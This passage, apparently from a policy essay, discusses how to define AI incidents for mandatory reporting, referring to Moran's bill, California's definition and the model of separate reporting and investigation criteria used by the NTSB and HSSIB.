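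The strongest objection is that people disagree about what counts as an incident. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents were reportable, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Defining an incident may be even harder for AI. Moran's bill would make developers report some dangerous capabilities as well as events, so a developer might have to file a report because a model could help hackers, even if it had never done so. California's definition is too narrow, since it missed an attack that became international news.

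Congress could set different criteria for reporting and investigating. It could require developers to report a wide range of events, including near misses, and let the investigator choose a few to investigate, as HSSIB does with hospital incidents and the NTSB does with road crashes. The investigator would then miss some important cases, as the NTSB may have done with Cruise. A broad reporting duty would also need precise wording, because developers can be fined for not complying. But if the investigator could take up any incident that a developer had to report, a company would have less room to argue in court that its accident was outside the investigator's authority.
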